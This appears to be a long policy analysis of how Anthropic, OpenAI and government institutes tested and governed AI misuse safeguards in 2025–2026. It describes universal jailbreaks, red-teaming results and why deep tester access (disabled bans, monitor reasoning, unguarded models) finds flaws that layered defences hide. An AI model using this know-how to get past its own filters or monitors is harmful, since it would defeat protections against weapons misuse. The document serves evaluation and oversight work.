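Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the redacted public version of the internal document. The policy required safeguards that made Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, a phrase Anthropic acknowledges people could reasonably read in several ways. Anthropic took it to mean that it must identify the most likely ways AI could help someone build such a weapon and create "significant obstacles" to them. It rejected readings that required the safeguards to work every time or to block even very unlikely routes. It also set no numerical target, because it lacked solid real-world statistics to calculate the risk.

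Some reading of this kind was necessary because no safeguards are perfect, but this one seems looser than the policy's red-teaming requirement. That requirement was to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help. The policy also gave the RSO the job of interpreting it, so the same officer could decide what the standard meant and whether Anthropic had met it.

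Anthropic expected a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worried most about universal jailbreaks that preserve the quality of the answers, since many jailbreaks make a model vaguer or less accurate. Its main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that filter questions and answers. Slower classifiers searched for jailbreaks afterwards. Anthropic also paid outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting universal jailbreaks, and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for new ones.

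The best evidence from human attackers came from a public challenge in which participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. In an earlier trial, 405 invited red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on most questions.

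Both exercises used earlier classifiers rather than the final configuration. Anthropic warned that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to beat, because they were smaller and meant to block fewer innocent requests. It therefore tested the release version against attacks that had worked on an early version. The release version blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the system that had survived the 3,000 hours. This is good evidence that the new classifiers were no weaker against known attacks, but weak evidence about attacks nobody had tried. Red-teamers and bounty hunters did find "a small number" of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic had fixes for all of them, but the public report doesn't give the exact number or how long they took to find.

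Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak would help a novice. It gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no biology experience, up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight used the internet, eight used a model without safeguards, and eight used a model with safeguards and a tool that ran a real jailbreak. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than everyone else. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as those with only the internet, even though they got an extra day because of technical problems.

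This trial had only eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. It was still more informative than OpenAI's quizzes on anthrax and abrin, because results from the group using the unguarded model showed that the test could detect help from a model. Anthropic cautions against assuming that the result applies to other jailbreaks.

The rest of the argument depended on repairing safeguards quickly. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, though deployment could take days. However, the share of legitimate advanced biology questions that the classifier wrongly flagged rose from 17.9% to 21.5% in one test set.

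Anthropic concluded that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available for at most one day in every five to ten. On that estimate, someone working on a weapon for 60 days could have up to

60 × 0.1 = 6 to 60 × 0.2 = 12

days with a working jailbreak. A few dozen questions would fit easily into one afternoon, and Anthropic admits to some uncertainty about whether a novice could get a useful plan quickly and carry it out alone. It left such short interactions out of its main analysis because it considered them less likely to succeed, though it believed the safeguards would reduce that risk too.

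An outsider cannot properly check that assumption, because Anthropic publishes only a summary of its threat models and withholds its account of how the safeguards apply when Claude runs on a partner's systems. Both subjects are among the seven criteria that the policy set for the deployment half of ASL-3. The public version also leaves out what the internal reviewers criticised and how the CEO and the RSO responded, which Anthropic could probably have summarised without helping attackers. UK AISI, which is outside the company, also tested the safeguards in 2025.

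### Who holds the officer to account

Version 2.2 calls the RSO "a designated member of staff" but does not name the officer or say who supervises them. The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), also omits these details. Neither version bars a founder, a large shareholder or an executive with other duties from holding the post, and neither gives the officer a fixed term or protection from dismissal.

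A founder or senior executive serving as RSO would have a conflict of interest, because they may own a valuable stake in the company, may have helped set the launch date, and may have managed the teams whose safeguards are under review. The job itself also creates a conflict. The RSO must make sure that the safety work has enough resources and then judge whether it succeeded, so an RSO who finds the safeguards inadequate may be admitting their own failure.

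But seniority has advantages. A junior officer with no shares would look more independent, but would find it much harder to tell the chief executive that a flagship model has to wait. A founder can do that without fearing for their career, and is likely to know where the weak spots are. It would be better to have a senior officer whom the board appoints and only the board can remove, with no responsibility for products and no pay that depends on a launch, but Anthropic's policy requires none of these conditions.

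Staff can report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish. Under version 2.2, anonymous reports went to the RSO, and Anthropic promised a way to escalate them to a board member if they concerned the RSO's own conduct. This was awkward because an employee who thought the RSO had misread the policy would normally have to complain to the RSO. In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised reporting policy that added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026).

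Version 3.4 lets staff take complaints to at least one other executive, who must not report to the RSO. If a complaint is about the RSO, a board member must also receive it. The board gets quarterly updates on all complaints, whether or not Anthropic has substantiated them, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

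In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal in every case. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these breaches, but they were procedural, and it is much easier to admit to a late test than to a release that should not have happened.

### The end of the promise to pause

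Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on February 24, 2026, and replaced most of the old system. Under the old system, Anthropic had promised to hold back a model until its safeguards met a standard, whatever the commercial cost. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations unless others do.

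Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, differs from version 2.2 on several points:

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Safeguards Report on whether the protections meet a standard | Risk Report every three to six months on all public models and some internal ones |
| What Anthropic must argue | The safeguards meet ASL-3 | The benefits of its models justify the risks that remain |
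| If the argument fails | Restrict deployment and further training | Anthropic must delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |
| Who decides | CEO and RSO | CEO and RSO, with board and Trust approval in one case |
| When the board and the Trust hear | Before Anthropic goes ahead | Promptly after the CEO and RSO approve the Risk Report |

The RSO's formal powers are much the same. The officer still approves deployment decisions, interprets the policy and, with the CEO, has the final word on whether a risk assessment is adequate. But the two now have more discretion, because they make a broad judgement about costs and benefits, whereas version 2.2 required them to find that the safeguards met a published standard.

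Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of how the new model changes the risks, for example in the system card. For other releases, the policy lets Anthropic rely on its earlier analysis. A single judgment that safeguards are sufficient can therefore cover several models, as it can at OpenAI.

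The board and the Trust gained a veto in one situation. Both must approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models already pose similar risks. OpenAI's clause on marginal risk has no such requirement. Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. The veto is weakened because the CEO and the RSO are well placed to influence whether the argument about rivals is judged to play "a major role", and so whether approval is needed.

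Anthropic's reason for the rewrite is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still held a similar view in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that halting AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, though he wanted the industry to slow down.

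The old promise also had an exception for rare cases, and the rewrite turned it into a general principle. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

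Anthropic gave up some of its unilateral promises, but it still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against people who want help with known chemical or biological weapons. Its commitments on new kinds of weapons are less reassuring. It recommends that developers make their models hard to jailbreak reliably, even for well-funded expert teams, but it promises only to apply ASL-3-level protections to a wider range of uses.

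### What critics and defenders make of the rewrite

The commentator Zvi's main objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is that Anthropic now asks for a "strong argument" that its models are safe, and Anthropic itself judges whether the argument is strong. Zvi argues that a company that badly wants to release a model can always find an argument that convinces its own leaders. In Zvi's view, the old levels were valuable to outsiders because they constrained Anthropic, or at least forced it to admit when it had broken a commitment.

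Zvi also writes that the policy has "no pre-deployment gate mechanism". This slightly overstates the problem, since the RSO must still approve deployment decisions, but the objection is right in substance. The policy doesn't require any particular result on a published test before the RSO can approve a deployment. The commitments about competitors also have a large gap. They apply when Anthropic is clearly ahead or when its rivals have strong safeguards, but Zvi points out that they omit the most likely case, a close rival with weaker safeguards.

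*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more favourable. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep, though its final judgement depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react. This is a good defence if Anthropic would have broken the old promise under pressure, but Anthropic withdrew the promise before finding out. A public promise also changes what a company does under pressure, because breaking it is embarrassing.

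The critics and defenders agree on some points. Zvi welcomes the board and Trust veto, and wants it to cover any substantial increase in capability. He also sees a benefit in Risk Reports that cannot block a release, since their writers have less reason to play down bad news. He accepts Anthropic's argument that classifiers, monitoring and a shortage of capable attackers together keep the risk from ordinary biological and chemical weapons low for now.

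### Outside review of the Risk Reports

Version 3.4 of the policy requires a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has found able to automate AI research and the public version of the report has significant redactions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to demand a review, and it must approve the reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive an almost unredacted report and may publish anything that is not confidential, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

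METR's reviews came with different terms. Its staff examined parts of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) looked at whether the models might act against human interests of their own accord. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. The veto still weakens the review as evidence, since a harsher one might have stayed private.

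METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a deeper review, followed on November 5. The reviewers received a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other confidential data. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but disagreed about an early-warning threshold for automated research, which they thought the models had plausibly already crossed. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether any of the findings depended heavily on the missing material.

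The disagreement over the threshold matters because Anthropic's own finding that a model can automate AI research is one of the conditions for a compulsory external review. A company that is slow to reach that finding can therefore delay the review.

Access has improved since the first of these reviews. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

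Neither of METR's two reviews covered the filters that stop people from getting help with weapons, and the August Risk Report included an example of what can go wrong with them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result.

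Anthropic had anticipated this kind of failure in a footnote to its 2025 Safeguards Report. It wrote that if its output classifiers went down and Claude answered harmful questions, this would be somewhat worse than a period with a universal jailbreak in circulation, but it expected such events to be rare. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger was probably much lower than one would infer from the number of exchanges. But thousands of hours of red-teaming cannot prevent harmful answers while the filter is off. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the failure, though an outside reviewer who could inspect the live systems might have found it months earlier.

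### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview and delaying later models

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a restricted group instead of the general public. Such a release relies mainly on what OpenAI calls trust-based access, so the judge has to ask whether the chosen users are trustworthy, whether someone could steal their login details, and whether the developer would notice. In a similar approach described in the 2025 Safeguards Report, Anthropic vetted trusted customers by hand, monitored how they used the model and watched for leaked credentials.

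Restricting access is a strong protection against novices, the main concern in Anthropic's threat models, because they cannot jailbreak a model they cannot reach. But it also shuts out most legitimate users and lets the developer choose who benefits. If the company later wants to sell an equally capable model to everyone, it will still have to make the decision about filters.

The Responsible Scaling Policy gives little guidance on when to restrict a model. Anthropic had promised to keep assessing models for advanced hacking abilities, and version 2.2 mentioned tiered access as an option for models that had them. Zvi noticed that version 3.0 dropped cyberattacks from the policy, and version 3.4 has no threshold for them either. Anthropic's leadership would therefore have to use its own judgement, rather than a published rule, to decide whether to restrict a model because of its hacking abilities.

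Anthropic used the same discretion in November, when it delayed general release of its newest models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic gave its researchers six more weeks to improve them and said it might extend the delay in January. It had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

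Anthropic had recently become better at finding such weaknesses. One of its goals was to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met that goal in October, after comparing an automated red-teaming system with several months of bounty results on its biological weapons classifiers.

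The delay is the clearest known case of Anthropic finding its own safeguards insufficient, and it came nine months after the company gave up its promise to pause. This supports Anthropic's claim that it can still be cautious without a binding rule, since a company that only wanted to look careful would have chosen a less drastic step than postponing its best models. But in his statement, Amodei did not define the standard that the classifiers failed to meet or say what part the RSO played. If Anthropic releases the models in January, outsiders will need to know both the standard and the new test results to tell whether the classifiers improved or the company lowered its standard.

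## Government testers with deep access: ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025

British and American government testers spent much of 2025 attacking OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, often with information that no real attacker would have. They found serious faults, and the companies fixed many of them. The testers had no say over the releases, and most of what the public knows about their findings comes from the companies.

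### What UK AISI promises

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute grew out of a taskforce that had started work in April 2023, according to OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It is a publicly funded part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

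UK AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop a release. It relies on voluntary arrangements that began at the 2023 summit, where Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations. According to *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), the British government has since signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with the institute. By the time of that review, the institute's staff had tested more than 30 models.

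UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that the institute is "not a regulator" and does not aim to designate any system as safe. The institute gives developers feedback with no warranty of accuracy and leaves release decisions to them. It cannot test every model, so it picks those that seem most likely to have harmful abilities. It keeps its methods confidential to stop developers from gaming the tests and publishes only selected results.

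Public funding removes one conflict of interest, but the government has other interests in the industry. In a March 2026 written answer, included in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said part of the institute's work was to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth". That aim does not necessarily bias test results, but a government that is trying to attract AI companies has a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

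### From May to August inside OpenAI's safeguards

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025. It continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the two teams met about once a week. The testers would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the testers would attack again. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the institute received:

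- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, which had certain guardrails removed so that they would answer harmful requests
- OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitors
- test set-ups with selected protections switched off, including the system that bans accounts.

The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product's code, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained some of its classifiers. It also used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitors. Some of the most useful findings came from testing the whole product, which let UK AISI find configuration faults that allowed harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

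Seven of the attacks were universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. The testers found them over four rounds, starting with the older o3 model and earlier safeguards. OpenAI patched all seven before it published the system card, but wrote there that it would share the updated system with the testers for further tests. This suggests that they had not yet attacked the version with all the fixes. OpenAI supplied the biological questions for this exercise too, so the results depend partly on how well it chose them.

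The SAG had found GPT-5's safeguards sufficient, but OpenAI released the model with a known jailbreak that evaded every layer of protection. UK AISI had found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's refusals without making its answers worse, and OpenAI's monitor caught the resulting answers in all but this one case. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on release day, describes the remaining jailbreak as "being patched". OpenAI gave no date for the fix in its account of the collaboration five weeks later.

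In its defence, OpenAI argued that anyone building this jailbreak would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost their account. According to OpenAI, UK AISI similarly judged that by the end of testing, the safeguards were substantially stronger, and developing a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags.

This argument is reasonable for the person who invents a jailbreak, but weaker for people who copy a finished one, because they can skip most of the failed attempts that would have exposed them. An inventor could also spread the attempts over several accounts. The review *ChatGPT Agent*, which examined the earlier release, doubted that bans would work and considered persistent jailbreaking the weakest point in OpenAI's case.

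In its closing argument for GPT-5, OpenAI does not directly address this jailbreak, which it knew about and had not finished fixing. As it did for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI accepts the risk of "previously unknown" universal jailbreaks and then lists other remaining risks, such as grey areas in the policy. The known jailbreak belonged on that list. The risk may have been small if the patch was hours away and only the testers knew the method, but OpenAI could have explained that in a sentence.

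### Why deep access finds more

Several other groups attacked GPT-5 before its release, and their results give a rough idea of how much the institute's access helped. One was Gray Swan, a security company that runs a public platform for jailbreak contests. All the figures below come from OpenAI.

| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 contractors with biology doctorates | About 380 hours in ten days | 46 reports of possible jailbreaks, three with practically useful information; the monitor would have blocked those three |
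| FAR.AI | 80 hours in one week | Several partial weaknesses, and one possible route past the monitoring that made the answers much worse |
| Gray Swan's participants | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality reports; of 60 examples that OpenAI checked, the monitor would have blocked 58 and the other two were grading errors |
| UK AISI | Repeated rounds from May to August, with deep access | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which evaded every layer without making the answers worse |

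Only UK AISI got good answers past the whole safeguard system. It also had more time than the others and may have had better attackers, so its success can't be attributed to access alone. Still, there are good reasons to expect each kind of access to help.

Being able to switch off protections matters because layers hide each other's faults. Suppose that a product has three layers and each independently stops 90% of attacks. An attack on the whole product succeeds with probability

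0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

so testers would need about 1,000 attempts, on average, to see one success. If they can attack each layer alone, they need about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in all, to find a weakness in every one. They must still find a single attack that beats all three together, but they now know where to look. Somebody testing the public product might give up after 500 failures and report that it seemed solid.

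Testers learn more from each blocked attempt when they can read the monitor's reasoning. A member of the public sees only that the answer didn't appear. Testers can see whether the monitor identified the danger or blocked the answer for an irrelevant reason, in which case a slightly different request might get through. With the internal policy, they can also compare what OpenAI meant to forbid with what its monitors actually stop, and they may find that the policy itself permits something dangerous.

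Helpful-only models, which lack safeguards, give testers a standard of comparison. When a jailbroken model gives a vague or inaccurate answer, testers can compare it with the helpful-only version's answer to see whether the jailbreak degraded the response or the model lacked the capability to begin with. Without that comparison, a developer could mistake a model's lack of capability for good protection, or treat a harmless jailbreak as an emergency.

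When account bans are turned off, a small team can work at full speed and explore attacks that would otherwise take a patient criminal many accounts. But the exercise then doesn't test the bans. OpenAI's claim that enforcement would have caught the inventor of the GPT-5 jailbreak is therefore based on a count of the flags, not on an attempt to build the jailbreak while avoiding a real ban.

Repeated rounds of testing show whether a repair works. A developer that receives only one report, at the end of a contract, can block the exact attack it describes without fixing the underlying weakness. If the same testers return a week later, they will probably try a variation of that attack first.

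This help also makes deep testing a poor guide to how often ordinary attackers will succeed. OpenAI notes that some of the flaws would be much harder to find without the institute's access and expertise. The institute found a real flaw in GPT-5, but its success doesn't show how long a criminal would have needed to find it.

After GPT-5 was released, at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it, according to SC Media. These claims are hard to compare with UK AISI's finding, because tricking the model into one forbidden answer is much easier than getting good answers about biological weapons past every layer of safeguards.

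### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's staff learn how the system was built, and they later attacked the released product. The two flaws they found were of a different kind, because the victim would have been the user. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in.

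CAISI's team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections stood in the way. After further analysis, the team combined the flaws with another type of attack and built a proof of concept that worked about 50% of the time. That rate would still be useful to an attacker who could try it on many users. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

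These findings show that a product can pass a careful internal review and still reach the public with a serious fault. They do not contradict the SAG's verdict, which concerned a different danger, biological misuse. OpenAI has not said how long the released product had the flaws before CAISI found them.

The first assessment was mistaken because two flaws that looked harmless became dangerous when somebody combined them with a third weakness. Reviewers of misuse safeguards should therefore also ask whether a skilled attacker could combine partial vulnerabilities, even when none of them defeats the whole system alone. FAR.AI found three such vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, each of which got past some layers but not others.

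### The same testers and Anthropic's classifiers

UK AISI and CAISI also tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, before and after the company released Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic gave them models with every level of protection from none to full, details of how the safeguards worked, a list of known weaknesses, and live access to the classifiers' scores. The teams were in contact every day during critical phases. This account comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

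The testers found a range of faults. Some let an attacker bypass an early classifier entirely, and Anthropic patched those. One universal jailbreak exposed a deeper problem, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. As of September 2025, the testers had also recently built an automated system that turned a fairly weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences.

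Anthropic does not say which of these faults were found after it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, so outsiders cannot tell whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved the design that Anthropic later had to restructure or the restructured version. Giving a date for each finding would have made this clear without helping an attacker.

The government teams looked for jailbreaks, and Anthropic also showed them its Safeguards Reports. They questioned the company's assumptions about evidence, monitoring and rapid response, and identified places where its threat models might need more support. This is close to the work of a judge, because the testers were examining the argument for release as well as the filters. But Anthropic describes their advice only in general terms, and does not say which assumptions they doubted or whether it changed its mind about any of them.

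The two governments added little to the public record. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but refers readers to the companies' blog posts for the findings. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, does the same. Beaumont later put the total at "dozens of vulnerabilities" across the two companies' biological safeguards.

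Both companies deserve credit for disclosing faults they could have kept quiet, but they also chose which faults to describe. Even UK AISI's favourable opinion of OpenAI's progress reached the public in OpenAI's words. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts that require its hired assessors to get OpenAI's approval before they publish. It lists OpenAI's work with the government institutes separately and does not give the terms of that work.

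### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI published more of its own evidence in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Its staff had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers to forbidden questions were almost as accurate as those of an unguarded model of similar ability. An expert needed ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later, a 40-fold difference in effort.

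Seven hours was a day's work for a specialist, and the UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The first attack used a weakness that was already public, while the second required a new universal jailbreak.

That difference is better evidence of progress than the figure of 40, which seems to rest on one successful search per model. Luck plays a large part in such searches. Suppose that the time to a first success follows an exponential distribution, a standard model for unpredictable waiting times. If two models are equally hard to break, the longer of two such times will be less than 39 times the shorter in 95% of cases. The 95% confidence interval for the true ratio then runs from

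40 / 39 ≈ 1 to 40 × 39 = 1,560

The model is crude, and the institute's experts surely learned more from their seven hours than a single number can show. But the figure does not show that safeguards in general become 40 times stronger every six months, and the institute does not claim that it does. It describes progress as uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and protection was usually much weaker outside biology. Occasionally an AI model answered a malicious request without any jailbreak.

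More capable models were not reliably better protected either. In data from a public contest the institute ran with Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them.

The number of hours an expert needs to break a safeguard may also become a less meaningful measure as attackers automate. In February 2026, UK AISI described a technique called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. To break a safeguard that once took an expert a day, an attacker might then need mostly computing time.

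### What anonymous results can tell a reader

The *Trends Report* does not name the models or companies behind its results. In some cases the institute tested a model before its release, or with safeguards that differed from the public version's. The results support the general point that experts can break any leading model given enough time, but they provide little information about a particular release.

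Someone deciding whether to trust ChatGPT Agent can't learn from the report whether it was one of the two models compared, how long its safeguards held, or whether the institute ever retested the patched version. OpenAI's system card is more informative. If a developer publishes nothing about government testing, readers may not know whether the institute tested its model, so they may be unable to tell whether the finding of a universal jailbreak in "every system tested" applies to it.

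Anonymity is partly justified because developers take part voluntarily and might refuse if they expected a bad result to appear under their name. Naming a model with an unfixed vulnerability would also tell attackers which model to target, though this reason mostly stops applying once the developer has fixed it. But anonymity benefits careless developers most, because companies whose models fell to basic jailbreaks avoided embarrassment and those that had invested in strong protection could not cite an official comparison.

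The British government has more information than the public does. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* says that the institute shares findings with British and American policymakers and national security partners. The institute also names models when it publishes some other kinds of test. In November 2025, for example, it described its tests of whether three named Claude models would act against their users' intentions. It could probably do something similar for safeguards by waiting an agreed time for repairs and then publishing how many hours its experts needed to break each named model.

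### Finding faults and approving a release

UK AISI's task in 2025 was to find faults for OpenAI to fix, but judging whether the safeguards suffice requires estimating how hard it would be to find another fault once the known ones are fixed. The review *ChatGPT Agent* says this was unclear after OpenAI had fixed the seven jailbreaks and the problems FAR.AI found.

The best evidence would be a new attack on the final configuration, with a record of how long it took. OpenAI said attacks had become difficult by the end of the summer, which is encouraging, but it gave no number of hours or flags. A judge would also need a standard, set in advance, for how difficult an attack must be. The institute did not publish one for either release.

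UK AISI doesn't pass or fail models, so the news that it has tested one is weak evidence that the model's safeguards are good. The same sentence can appear in a system card whether the safeguards are poor or excellent. Reading it might make an outsider slightly more confident if they think careful companies are more likely to invite testers in. The details of the testing can change their confidence much more, in either direction, especially how long the attacks took and whether the fixes withstood a second attempt.

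Companies probably gave the institute better access than they would have voluntarily given a regulator, because the institute could not block a launch. Anthropic handed over a list of its own known weaknesses, and might have been slower to do so if the recipient could have used the list to stop a release. A government that certified models would also share the blame for any that later caused harm, which might make it too cautious or reluctant to admit a mistake.

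But in 2025 the company still weighed the findings. When UK AISI found a jailbreak that defeated every layer of GPT-5's protection, OpenAI decided to go ahead with the release while it worked on a patch. The system card does not record whether the testers thought the release should wait. Publishing their view would have required no new legal power and no description of the attack.

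## GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6: release after testers broke the safeguards

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July, UK AISI broke both models' safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI made repairs and released both models. UK AISI could not check whether the repairs to GPT-5.5 worked. For GPT-5.6, it expected further testing to find more jailbreaks, and OpenAI published that expectation in the model's system card.

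### The order of events in April

GPT-5.5 was good enough at hacking for its safeguards to matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that in one of ten attempts in UK AISI's tests, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. UK AISI thought this might mean the model could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once inside them. Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, found that it gave significant help to novices and moderately skilled hackers. OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity but not Critical, partly because it had not produced a complete, working attack on well-defended real software.

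OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests. It also used two-stage monitoring and account bans, as it had for biology in ChatGPT Agent. Security professionals who verified their identity could apply to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme giving vetted users help that OpenAI withholds from everyone else.

UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied, including in tasks where the model acted over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final configuration worked. OpenAI released the model on April 23.

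The SAG found that the cyber safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. OpenAI gives no dates for UK AISI's attack, the repairs or the SAG's finding, so outsiders can't tell whether the SAG knew, when it reached its finding, that UK AISI had not been able to check the repairs.

OpenAI relied on other outside testers for evidence about the final version. It says the launch configuration blocked all the verified, high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its external red-teaming campaigns. It describes UK AISI's work separately, so this doesn't seem to cover the institute's jailbreak. OpenAI also reports that later configurations held up better against jailbreak strategies seen earlier, which may include UK AISI's. OpenAI probably tried the six-hour jailbreak on the final version, but the card does not give the result.

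The card also omits the names of the organisations that ran the campaigns and the hours they spent, though OpenAI had published such figures for GPT-5. Without these details, an outsider cannot tell whether the red-teamers searched hard for new jailbreaks or mostly confirmed that old ones had stopped working.

### What UK AISI published

UK AISI published its own account about a week after the release, and the blogger Simon Willison (2026) linked to it on April 30. The account named the model, whereas the safeguard results in the institute's *Trends Report* were anonymous. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI confirmed the universal jailbreak, the later updates and its inability to verify the final version, so OpenAI had evidently not softened the finding in its system card.

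The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* places the configuration problem in "the deployed version", while OpenAI's card places it in the version provided to UK AISI. If OpenAI is right, the institute's test was invalid but the public may have had working safeguards, whereas The Decoder's account would mean that OpenAI may have launched the product with faulty ones. OpenAI's account is more likely to be correct because it is first-hand and The Decoder was summarising. But OpenAI could have removed the doubt by explaining what the problem was, when somebody noticed it and whether it ever affected customers.

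### Why the last repair goes untested

A final configuration includes the model, its filters, the thresholds at which they block an answer, and many other settings. Developers may keep adjusting all of these until launch. Like UK AISI, SecureBio did not test the final version of GPT-5.5 before release. Between April 2 and April 9, it tested two pre-release versions that differed slightly from the one OpenAI released, and it planned to repeat its tests on the released model.

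A rough calculation shows how much testing UK AISI would have needed. Suppose again that the time to find a universal jailbreak follows an exponential distribution, and that it averaged six hours before the repairs. If the repairs had achieved nothing, the chance that the testers would search for *t* hours without success is e^(−*t*/6). That chance falls to 5% when

*t* = 6 × ln 20 ≈ 18 hours

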